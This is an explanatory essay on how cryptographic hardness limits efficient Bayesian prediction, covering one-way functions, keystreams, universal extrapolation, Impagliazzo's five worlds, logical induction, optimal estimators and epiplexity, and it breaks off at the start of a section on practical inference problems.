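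Multiplying two large random primes is the best-known candidate. Others rely on discrete logarithms or on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Quantum computers could break the candidates based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The reverse implication is unknown, so anyone who relies on one-way functions assumes more than P ≠ NP. (Levin did construct a single function that is one-way if any function is.)

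Here is the simplest hard posterior. Draw $s$ at random and publish $f(s)$. Producing the pair $(s, f(s))$ is easy, since it takes $n$ coin flips and one run of $f$. An agent that sees only $y = f(s)$ has a very simple posterior over $s$, which gives equal probability to every input that $f$ maps to $y$ and zero to all others. But a single sample from this posterior is an input that maps to $y$, so a fast method of drawing such samples would invert $f$. (A similar construction makes posterior sampling hard for diffusion models, which the section on trained networks covers.)

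Cooper's theorem leaves open whether anyone would ever meet a hard network. In this model, almost all the evidence is hard.

The converse also holds. Any efficient model is a program that turns coin flips $r$ into a hidden cause $h(r)$ and evidence $e(r)$. To sample from the posterior given some evidence, it is enough to pick $r'$ at random from the coin flips that produce that evidence and report $h(r')$. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that if there are no one-way functions, a fast algorithm can do this, with nearly the right probabilities, for almost all evidence that the model generates. So fast approximate sampling from the posterior given typical evidence is possible for every efficient model exactly when one-way functions don't exist. This covers the case of fifty independent findings with a joint probability of $2^{-50}$, because no particular set of findings is unusual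 even though each is improbable.

A single yes/no question can be hard for the same reason. Suppose $f$ is one-to-one, and an agent is given $f(s)$ and a random selection of positions in $s$, and asked whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. The given information determines the answer, so the posterior is 0 or 1. But Oded Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any fast method of guessing the answer noticeably better than a coin flip could also be used to invert $f$. A fast agent can therefore do no better than a belief of about one half, which has an excess log loss of 1 bit. The argument from 3-SAT gave the same figure, but only for some networks.

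### The keystream

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program $G$ that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. For every polynomial-time test $D$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\big|$$

is smaller than $1/n^c$ for every $c$ once $n$ is large, where $u$ is a string of fair coin flips as long as $G(s)$. If $f$ is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of each length, the yes/no question above gives a generator. Start from $s$, output the answer, replace $s$ by $f(s)$, output the answer for the new string, and so on. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to build a generator from any one-way function.

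Stream ciphers are the practical version. They hide a message by combining it with a keystream, a long string of bits that a public program computes from a short secret key. Suppose the key is chosen by 128 coin flips. An agent who knows the program but not the key sees the keystream one bit at a time and assigns a probability to each bit before seeing it.

A Bayesian with unlimited computation starts with $2^{128}$ equally probable keys and discards each one when it disagrees with the stream. Its total log loss is the sum of its losses on the individual bits, which equals $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave in advance to the whole stream $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

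$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 P(b_i \mid b_1, \dots, b_{i-1}) = -\log_2 P(b_1, \dots, b_N) \le 128$$

The bound holds because the true key has a prior probability of $2^{-128}$ and produces this stream with certainty. Each bit rules out about half of the remaining keys. After 140 bits, the true key is almost certainly the only one left, so the agent predicts every later bit without error.

A fast predictor can't reliably achieve a total loss far below $N$ bits on an $N$-bit keystream from a secure generator. Its forecasts assign a probability $q$ to each possible stream, and its total loss is $-\log_2 q$ for the actual stream. At most $2^{N-k}$ streams can have a probability of $2^{-(N-k)}$ or more. If the bits are coin flips, the chance of a total loss at least $k$ bits below $N$ is therefore at most $2^{-k}$, or about one in a million for $k = 20$. A fast predictor that achieved a loss that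 low on keystreams noticeably more often would give a fast test for distinguishing keystreams from coin flips, and a secure generator passes all such tests.

Over one megabyte of keystream, or 8 million bits, the unlimited Bayesian loses at most 128 bits and the fast predictor loses about 8 million. By the definitions in the first section, the shortage of information ends after about 140 bits, and the rest of the fast predictor's loss is due to insufficient computation. More data doesn't help, and brute force doesn't either, because a billion machines each trying a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key.

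No real cipher has been proven secure, so the evidence for a given cipher's safety is that experts have attacked it for years without success. The theorems also concern keys of growing length $n$ and streams whose length is polynomial in $n$. With a fixed key length, trying every key takes a constant, though impractically long, time, and any generator with a fixed amount of memory eventually repeats itself. The predictor therefore "loses a bit per symbol for ever" only in the sense that no feasible amount of observation or computation reduces the loss.

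Running experiments doesn't help the agent either. One-way functions can also be used to build pseudorandom functions, where a secret key $s$ determines a yes/no answer $g_s(x)$ to every question $x$. An agent can ask as many questions as it has time for, choosing each based on earlier answers, and still guess the answer to any new question no better than chance. Impagliazzo and Levin conclude that attempts to learn anything about such a function are "absolutely fruitless".

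### Universal extrapolation

The agent in the keystream example knows the program, but usually an agent doesn't know what process generates its observations. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method for this situation. It gives every possible program some prior probability and favors short ones. No computer can run this method, because it requires knowing what every program would eventually print.

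Impagliazzo and Levin used a version with a time limit. Feed coin flips to a universal computer as its program and let it run for $T$ steps. Let $M_T(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. Now suppose the real process $\mu$ has a program of $d$ bits that runs within the time limit. The coin flips spell out that program with probability $2^{-d}$, so

$$M_T(x) \ge 2^{-d}\,\mu(x)$$

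for every $x$. Taking logarithms, an agent that predicts with $M_T$ loses at most $d$ bits more in total than an agent that knew $\mu$ from the start. If the program has 10,000 bits and the sequence has a million symbols, the average excess loss is at most 0.01 bits per symbol. For a symbol with that excess loss, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event is off by at most about 0.06.

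The prior $M_T$ is therefore an excellent basis for prediction if an agent can compute with it. Universal extrapolation is the task of predicting with $M_T$ in polynomial time. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

If one-way functions exist, there are keystreams that no fast algorithm can predict. A short program can pick a random key and print such a keystream, so a universal extrapolator would have to predict it. No fast universal extrapolator can then exist.

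If there are no one-way functions, an agent can extrapolate by inverting the universal computer. Given the observed sequence $x$, it looks for random coin flips that would make the computer's output begin with $x$. It then runs the computer on those flips, and the next symbol of output is a sample from the posterior under $M_T$. The inverter can fail on a small share of the outputs of $M_T$, and the real sequence comes from $\mu$, not $M_T$. But no sequence is more than $2^d$ times as probable under $\mu$ as under $M_T$, so for any fixed process $\mu$, an inverter with a low enough failure rate under $M_T$ also rarely fails on real data.

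Impagliazzo and Levin only outlined their proof and promised the details for a later version. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gave the first written proof of their central proposition 33 years later.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what theorists can prove, and gave each a name:

| World | What is true there | What a fast agent could predict |
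|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Any efficiently generated sequence; it could also approximate posteriors on every network |
| Heuristica | NP has hard problems, but they are easy on average | Any efficiently generated sequence, although some networks still defeat it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Typical sequences from any efficient process |
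| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Sequences with helpful structure, but not keystreams |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | As in Minicrypt |

In Heuristica, infeasible inference problems exist, but nobody can find them efficiently except by luck. Pessiland gets its name because hard problems are common there but useless for keeping secrets. It is still a good world for an agent that only wants accurate beliefs. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica", since weather forecasts there would be extremely precise. Acting well might still be hard, because choosing the best plan can require solving an optimization problem, which may remain infeasible in Pessiland.

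In Minicrypt, two people need to share a secret key before they can talk privately, while in Cryptomania they can agree on one even if an eavesdropper hears the whole conversation. This difference hardly matters to an agent predicting keystreams, since it fails in both.

Nobody knows which of these worlds is ours. Everyday internet security assumes that it is Cryptomania.

### Prediction and short descriptions

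Recent work connects the boundary between Pessiland and Minicrypt to a question about compression. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The time-bounded version, $K^t(x)$, counts only programs that finish within $t$ steps. No algorithm computes $K$ for all strings, but an algorithm can compute $K^t$ by running every short program for $t$ steps, which takes exponential time.

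Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial $p$, every fast algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the strings of length $n$, once $n is large enough. The equivalence holds for any polynomial time limit $t$ at least slightly greater than $n$, and the proof needs no unproven assumption.

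Most strings hardly compress at all, so an algorithm that outputs a 1,000-bit string's length as its complexity overstates the complexity by more than about 20 bits in only one case in a million. Doing slightly better than this would be enough to break every one-way function.

An inverter for one-way functions would compute $K^t$ because it could invert the function that takes a program and outputs the program's length together with whatever the program prints in $t$ steps. Given a string $z$, one can use the inverter to look for a program of length 1 that prints $z$, then one of length 2, and so on. The first length for which it succeeds is $K^t(z)$.

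The other direction uses keystreams. A megabyte of keystream can be generated quickly from a short description, the cipher's program and the key, while a megabyte of coin flips almost never can. Any method that always computed $K^t$ correctly could therefore tell keystreams from coin flips. But keystreams are a tiny share of all strings, so a method that is only usually right might be wrong on exactly those. Liu and Pass solve this problem with generators that add only a few bits to the key and preserve nearly all of its randomness. The outputs are then too common for a usually correct method to fail on all of them.

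### Learning without one-way functions

Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper shows how much an agent could learn if there were no one-way functions. In one task it considers, which Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2006, two people share a secret and exchange messages, and they may change their behavior as they go. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the secret has to imitate one of them well enough that the other wouldn't notice.

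Unlike Naor and Rothblum's eavesdropper, Hirahara and Nanashima's doesn't need to know the program that the two people are following. For a secret of $s$ bits, an error of $\varepsilon$ and a failure rate of $\delta$, it observes about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages, compared with $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$ for the earlier eavesdropper. Ignoring constant factors, a 1,000-bit secret with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1 requires a million messages instead of a billion.

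They also prove that several learning tasks are equivalent, because each is feasible on average exactly when one-way functions don't exist. In one task, the learner must label new examples about as well as any rule could, without knowing what process generates them. In another, the learner may choose its own questions and only has to do slightly better than a coin flip. A general method for the second task, which looks far easier, would also give one for the first. The cryptographic limit therefore applies even to an agent that settles for slightly useful predictions.

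These results hold for typical secrets, but for a particular secret the running time grows exponentially with its computational depth, which is roughly the length of its shortest fast description minus the length of its shortest description of any kind. A complete table of the best moves in chess is probably a deep string. It has a short description, "work out perfect play from the rules", but a program that had to print the table quickly might need to contain most of it. Fast processes rarely produce deep strings. The probability that such a process outputs a string of depth $k$ or more shrinks like $2^{-k}$, up to a polynomial factor.

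### Efficient versions of Solomonoff's method

Solomonoff's guarantee has no exception for deep secrets. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves a guarantee without that exception for fast predictors too, under a stronger assumption. It assumes that a fast randomized algorithm can take any string $x$ of length $n$ and any time limit $t$, and return a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x) + O(\log n)$. Given such an algorithm, the paper constructs a polynomial-time predictor that works on the output of every efficient random process, at almost every position, once the sequence is long enough compared with the program that generates it.

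The main idea is to divide the history in two. Most of it becomes "advice", which candidate programs can read without penalty, and only the last stretch remains as "context", which the programs have to reproduce. A sequence from an $s$-bit program has a total depth of at most about $s$. When the sequence is divided into many blocks, most blocks add very little depth to what came before them, so the older extrapolation method is fast on them.

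For one-bit symbols, the general version of the predictor needs a number of observations that grows like $s/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$, apart from logarithmic factors. With the same 1,000-bit program and accuracy as before, that is about $10^{14}$ observations. A second version needs only about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, but it must be given the length of the sequence in advance, and its running time grows like $t^{O(1/\delta)}$, where $t$ is the running time of the process.

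The assumption follows if every NP problem is easy on average, meaning that an algorithm may occasionally give up but never gives a wrong answer. It would therefore hold in Heuristica. The assumption is false if one-way functions exist, because an algorithm that estimated $K^t$ this well could distinguish keystreams from random strings. If cryptography is secure, the theorem is still true but does not provide a predictor.

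The abstract of the first version, which appeared in July 2025 as *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025), contains only results of this conditional kind. The revision adds one that Hirahara and Nanashima call unconditional. It concerns sources that are "prequentially compressible". To test whether a source is, split its output into blocks of a fixed length. Describe each block by a short program that prints it quickly when given all the earlier blocks. The source qualifies if, for any small fraction $\varepsilon$, some block length keeps the expected total length of these descriptions within $\varepsilon N$ bits of the source's entropy, where $N$ is the length of the output. (The entropy is the loss that an agent would expect if it knew the source and had unlimited computation.)

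Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of a source to any fixed accuracy if and only if the source is prequentially compressible. They also give a single family of algorithms, based on rejection sampling, that succeeds on every source where some fast algorithm does. The predictor generates random programs, lets each read the earlier blocks, discards those whose output doesn't match the part of the current block already seen, and takes the next bit from a program that survives. Even after a long history, the programs only have to match part of one block. If that part has 20 bits, about one program in a million survives, up to a constant factor. That factor may be large, and they warn that it could make the algorithm too slow for practical use.

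"Unconditional" means that the proofs of this equivalence and of the algorithm's success on compressible sources don't rely on any unproven conjecture. They don't show that all efficiently generated sources are compressible. If secure generators exist, their keystreams are not compressible, at least when the key grows with the stream, because otherwise the algorithm would predict them and the generators wouldn't be secure.

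With a key fixed at 128 bits, a long enough keystream does technically qualify, because each block could be millions of bits long and the cipher's program and key would describe it in a few thousand. But once the context was longer than the key, the predictor would have to generate at least about $2^{128}$ random programs before it found one with the right key, so it would do no better than trying every key in turn.

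### The gap between Pessiland and Minicrypt

If someone proved that Pessiland is impossible, the cryptographic argument for a limit on prediction would need only the weaker assumption that NP is hard on average, because that hardness would then guarantee that keystreams exist. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, restate the question of whether Pessiland is possible as a question about one learning problem.

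An agent receives labelled examples and has to estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts nearly all the labels. The estimate may be off by some factor, and the relevant factor depends on $\ell$, the "advice complexity" of the examples, which is roughly the number of extra bits a program needs to generate each example. If the labels come from a random yes/no function, $\ell$ is 1, because the program needs only the one-bit label for each example, even though a description of the whole function would be extremely long.

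For large $\ell$, they prove two equivalences:

- Some NP problem is hard on average exactly when this estimate is hard on average to within a factor of $\ell^{1-o(1)}$, which is slightly less than $\ell$.
- One-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average to within a factor of $C\ell$, for some constant $C$.

In Pessiland, the more precise estimate is hard and the less precise one is easy. The two factors are so close that such a world looks unlikely, a view Hirahara and Nanashima share. They also explain why closing the remaining gap may be difficult. The NP-hardness result behind their $\ell^{1-o(1)}$ factor can't be made much stronger unless NP is contained in coAM, which theorists don't expect. Improving the result about one-way functions instead would require reductions that choose each query based on earlier answers, but almost all known reductions in this area fix their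 queries in advance.

### Where the theory stands

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the field as of October 2026 and compares five learning abilities, each weaker than the last. The strongest is predicting every efficiently generated sequence, and the weakest is guessing, slightly better than chance, how a randomly chosen function labels random examples. Each ability implies all the weaker ones, so secure cryptography rules out all five by ruling out the weakest.

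It is an open question whether a fast way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would make NP easy on average. If it would, an agent that could find short descriptions of its data could also solve many search and planning problems.

All five abilities are very demanding in that the learner must handle any function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute, including functions built from ciphers. Goldberg and colleagues point out that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have fast algorithms. They also see no conflict with machine learning's practical success, since nobody has shown that deployed systems can learn such unrestricted functions or break any standard cryptographic assumption.

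## The case for judging accuracy relative to computing power

The results so far are about how closely an agent's beliefs match the exact posterior. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is the wrong standard for an agent with limited time. They would compare its beliefs with the best that an agent with the same computing power could have reached. Under that standard, an agent's beliefs can differ from the posterior without being mistaken.

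### Certainty about every logical truth

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how strict the exact standard is. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it is a truth of mathematics, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If $\varphi$ is false, its probability must be 0 for the same reason. An agent that hasn't computed the digit and assigns $\varphi$ a probability of 10% breaks these laws, although 10% looks like the sensible answer. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

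One of the main arguments for obeying the laws of probability is about betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true, at a price equal to its probability for the statement. If its probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that lose the agent money in every logically possible case. The agent in the example would pay 10 cents for a ticket on $\varphi$. If the digit isn't a 7, that ticket is worthless in every logically possible case, so it is a Dutch book by itself. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the argument implausibly strong, since the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

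They trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule: an agent's probabilities must respect an implication only once the agent has established it. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak required a rational agent to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs. These proposals excuse the agent that says 10%. But Hacking's rule also excuses an agent that says 99% for no reason, because it doesn't settle what the probability should be before there is a proof.

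### Whether coming close to Bayes is rational

The exact posterior can remain a standard even if nobody is blamed for missing it. Excess log loss can measure the distance from that standard, and nobody has a duty to reduce it to zero. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) defends the unbounded standard in this spirit, "if only as a bar for optimal epistemic performance".

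But Levy denies that an agent becomes rational by approximating Bayes. The arguments for Bayesianism, such as the Dutch book argument, support conforming to it exactly, and approximations generally don't meet their conditions. An agent that approximates Bayes can also commit classic fallacies. One of Levy's examples is research on how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In a 2013 model, people run a rough mental simulation of the physics, but only one or a few times. Later experiments found that people sometimes judge "the tower will fall and the red bricks will land in front of the blue ones" to be more probable than "the tower will fall", even though the first can't be more probable than the second.

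Simple arithmetic shows how a small number of samples can have this effect. Suppose the tower falls with probability 60%, and falls with the red bricks in front with probability 50%. An agent that answers each question from one fresh simulation says "yes" to the second and "no" to the first with probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. (Defenders of the model explain the fallacy differently, by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene.)

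Levy also considers the reply that people are "resource-rational", meaning that they make the best use of limited time and computation. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed this in 2020 as a more realistic standard. Levy objects that this standard concerns what is useful rather than what is true, since the best use of resources depends on the agent's goals. In Levy's view, we may want to be lenient about everyday judgments, but science still needs the full Bayesian standard.

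This objection works against standards that trade accuracy for other benefits, but it has less force against a standard that fixes the computing power and requires only accuracy. Computer scientists have proposed several standards of roughly this second kind.

### Estimates that no efficient rival improves on

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet. A car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend who is plainly guessing claims that the number isn't prime and offers odds of ten to one. Among numbers of this size, about one in sixteen is prime. This one is odd, and mental arithmetic shows that neither 3 nor 5 divides it, so the probability that it is prime rises to

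$$\frac{1}{\ln 7614829} \times 2 \times \frac{3}{2} \times \frac{5}{4} \approx 24\%$$

(Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 9%. The number is in fact 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but it was still worth taking.

We can extend the example to agents that do different amounts of work. The last column of this table gives the average squared difference between an agent's probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a prime and 0 otherwise:

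| Work done before answering | Probability that 7614829 is prime | Average squared error on numbers of this size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.059 |
| Dividing by 2, 3 and 5 | 24% | 0.048 |
| Dividing by every prime below 100 | 52% | 0.030 |
| Factoring the number | 0% | 0 |

For this plate, more work makes the belief worse until the last row, but on average each extra step helps. That is why Kosoy judges an agent by its average error over a stated distribution of questions.

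Let $\chi(x)$ be 1 if the right answer to question $x$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let $k$ measure the size of the questions. A polynomial-time estimator $P$ is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x) - \chi(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x) - \chi(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, so the answer is "yes" for about 30% of the questions to which they assign a probability of 30%. Adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive events gives an optimal estimate of the probability that either occurs. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of the probability of A given B. An agent can therefore keep much of probability theory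 without being certain of every logical truth.

The license plate example doesn't quite fit the definition, because a polynomial-time algorithm for recognizing primes has been known since 2002. An optimal estimator would use it and answer 0. The definition is more interesting for questions like the one Goldreich and Levin built from a one-way function. Kosoy shows that if one-way functions exist, the constant answer 1/2 is an optimal estimator for a question of that kind.

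Two general theorems describe when optimal estimators exist, both with a wider margin of error than the one above. The first covers every problem, but the estimator needs a short piece of "advice" for each problem size. The advice is the best program within certain limits on length and running time, and the theorem doesn't require a method for finding it.

The second theorem holds without such help if an efficient procedure can generate sample questions with answers that are right on average. The estimator then runs every program of up to $l$ bits on $l^4$ samples and keeps the one with the smallest error. With $l = 20$, that is two million programs and 160,000 samples, or more than 300 billion runs. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, so the result is more a proof that good estimators exist than a way to build one.

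### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Kosoy doubts that a statement such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because a bet on it might never be settled. Garrabrant and colleagues assign probabilities even to such statements, and they replace the Dutch book with a weaker test.

"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the agent sets new prices, and a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, using time polynomial in the number of the day. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with what has been proven so far. The trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level under any of these assignments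 but can rise without limit. An agent meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the theorem is proven. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day with no risk, so it exploits the market. An agent that buys a single worthless ticket on a digit of π loses 10 cents only once, which isn't exploitation in this sense. Showing that an agent is irrational by this criterion requires an efficient method of beating it repeatedly.

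The main theorem is that for any process of deduction, an algorithm exists whose prices meet the criterion. It relies on the fact that for any trader, there are prices at which the trader doesn't trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one as the days pass, and sets prices at which the combined trader makes essentially no profit. This requires traders to respond gradually to changes in price. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and no price would stop the trading.

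The criterion implies that each price converges to a limit, and that the limits obey all the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1. The agent also recognizes patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each output takes longer to compute than the last. The statement that the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down, and its price on day $n$ approaches $1 as $n$ grows, even if the program would not produce that output until long after day $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that some efficient method could find, a trader could use that method to make money.

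Some digits of π are too far out for any efficient method to predict. If no efficient way of selecting such digits picks 7s more or less often than average, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. So by this criterion, we should hold the belief that broke the laws of probability at the start of this section.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It takes far longer to run than the traders it has to withstand. Its guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about. It also lacks the attractive property of becoming certain of a general law as it checks every instance, because no computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

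### Predictions that pass every test in a class

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard for predictions about people or events in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Suppose a predictor $\tilde p$ assigns each borrower a probability of default. A test $A$ receives a borrower $i$ and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened, $o_i^*$, or a made-up one, $\tilde o_i$, drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor meets the standard if, for every test in a chosen class,

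$$\big|\Pr[A(i, o_i^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

This is the basic version, in which the tests can't examine the predictor. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls it the "no-access" version.

Suppose a tenth of borrowers are over 60 and half of them default, but a predictor gives everyone a 30% chance of default. Consider the test that outputs 1 when a borrower is over 60 and defaults. It outputs 1 for 5% of the real outcomes and 3% of the made-up ones, so the predictor fails if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. However, the predictor can be completely wrong about a group that is less than 1% of the population and still pass.

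A short calculation shows that a predictor that passes always exists. Let $c(i)$ be the difference between a test's chance of outputting 1 when borrower $i$ defaults and when $i$ doesn't, and let $p^*$ be the true probability. The gap between the two sides of the test is then the average of $(p^* - \tilde p)\,c$. If the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, change the prediction to $\tilde p + \varepsilon c$, keeping it between 0 and 1. The average squared distance between $\tilde p$ and $p^*$ falls by at least

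$$2\varepsilon \times \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$$

If the gap is below $-\varepsilon$, the procedure subtracts instead. Everyone's prediction starts at 1/2, so the squared distance is at most 1/4 and the procedure makes at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 2,500 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The predictor may therefore need up to 2,500 times as much computation as the tests it passes. Building it also requires finding a test that the current version fails. If one-way functions exist and the class contains all efficient tests, no fast method can find such a test in general.

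According to *Outcome Indistinguishability*, if a predictor passed every efficient test, even a scientist who doubted that nature follows any simple computational model could not refute its predictions by observation alone. The predictions could still be far from the truth. For example, giving each bit of a keystream a probability of 1/2 of being 1 passes every efficient test, although the key determines every bit.

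### Information for an observer with limited time

Recent work applies the same idea to information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider programs that can calculate and sample probabilities for some data $X$ within a time limit $T$. They choose the program $P^*$ that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can extract. The log loss of $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

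Time-bounded entropy lets us divide an agent's loss into three parts. The first is the ordinary entropy of the data. The second is the difference between time-bounded and ordinary entropy, which is the excess log loss of $P^*$. Anything beyond that is loss that the agent could have avoided with the computing power it had. (The division is only approximate, because $P^*$ also has to be short, and a longer program might predict slightly better.)

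Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure generator stretches $k$ random bits to $n$ bits, the time-bounded entropy of the output is almost $n$ for polynomial-time observers, while its ordinary entropy is at most $k$. The epiplexity is close to a constant because these observers can find almost no structure.

Finzi and colleagues also prove a result about Bayesian coherence. Let $x$ be a random string of length $n$ and $y = f(x)$, where $f$ is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of each length. With ordinary entropy, predicting $x$ and then $y$ gives the same total as predicting $y$ and then $x$. With time-bounded entropy, the second order gives a higher total, by an amount that grows faster than any multiple of $\log n$. They conclude that no polynomial-time model that fits $f$ in the forward direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem. If one did, sampling from its beliefs about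 $x$ given $y$ would invert $f$, as with the simplest hard posterior. An efficient agent that has learned how $f$ works therefore can't also be a coherent Bayesian about the inputs to $f$.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the network's loss curve during training and its final loss. They tried this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change at each step by a simple rule. The network had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. It quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54. So rule 54 had the most epiplexity, and rule 30 was nearly all entropy, even though all three rules are about equally short.

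In another experiment, they hid $h$ bits of the starting row and had a network predict the row that rule 30 produced after four steps. The network's total loss eventually fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible. But the computation this took grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the network had learned to try all $2^h$ possibilities.

On real data, English text had more epiplexity than chess games, and images had the least, with over 99% of their information looking random. A network learned more structure from the same chess games when it saw the final position before the moves, and it was then better at judging which side was ahead in new positions.

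Epiplexity measures how much an observer can learn, but what is learned may not be useful for a given task. The theory also proves less than the measurements suggest, since the existence proof gives data whose epiplexity grows only like $\log n$, far more slowly than the estimates for some natural data. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that a learner can discover a lot of structure in simulated price histories, but that the amount left to discover can shrink to almost nothing if the learner is given the simulator's code.

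### A rival with the key

Suppose three agents are predicting a keystream. The first has the key, so it predicts every bit correctly and has zero log loss. The second has no key and assigns probability 1/2 to each bit, for a log loss of 1 bit per symbol. The third also has no key but believes each bit has a 90% chance of being 1, and its log loss averages about 1.74 bits per symbol.

Once there is enough data to determine the key, the last two agents have excess losses of 1 and 1.74 bits by the exact standard. Their avoidable losses, judged relative to computing power, are 0 and 0.74 bits. The avoidable losses are better for deciding who reasoned badly. But if the agent that says 1/2 sells $1 tickets on the next bit at 50 cents, the agent with the key will take 50 cents from it every time, and so will any agent with enough time to work the key out. The seller loses this money even though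 its belief is optimal for its computing power. The new standards describe the limit on accurate belief that follows from cryptography, but they do not change it.

A logical inductor faces the same limit. With a fixed 128-bit key, it must eventually learn to predict the stream, because one of the efficient traders has the right key built in and would otherwise exploit the inductor. But the algorithm has no quick way to tell which trader that is, so learning takes about as much work as trying every key.

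The result also depends on how much computing power we allow. An agent allowed no arithmetic is optimal if it gives every seven-digit license plate number about a 6% chance of being prime, including those that end in 0. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework works with stricter definitions of an efficient trader, which would give "dumber" agents that run faster. The amount we allow has to reflect what the agent could really have computed, because otherwise any agent could meet the standard by claiming that it had very little computing power.

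Even with an agreed limit on computing power, showing that a belief falls short of the standard is much easier than showing that it meets the standard. Finding a better alternative that uses the same resources refutes a claim of optimality. Confirming the claim, as Kosoy observes, would require proving that no such alternative exists, and complexity theorists can rarely prove hardness results of this kind without relying on unproven assumptions.

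## Are the inference problems that arise in practice hard?

Some inference problems are hard, and if cryptography is secure, efficient processes can routinely generate hard ones. How much hard problems limit an agent's beliefs depends on how often the agent encounters them. Nobody has a representative sample of real inference problems, so the evidence comes from simplified models in which theorists can locate the boundary between easy and hard problems, and from fields where people have needed to compute posteriors for decades.

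### A threshold between easy and hard

In the earlier example, a security company wants a guard in at least one of the two towns on every road. Suppose each town independently hires a guard with probability $g$, and an agent learns that the company's requirement is met. The agent now wants to know the probability that a particular town has a guard.

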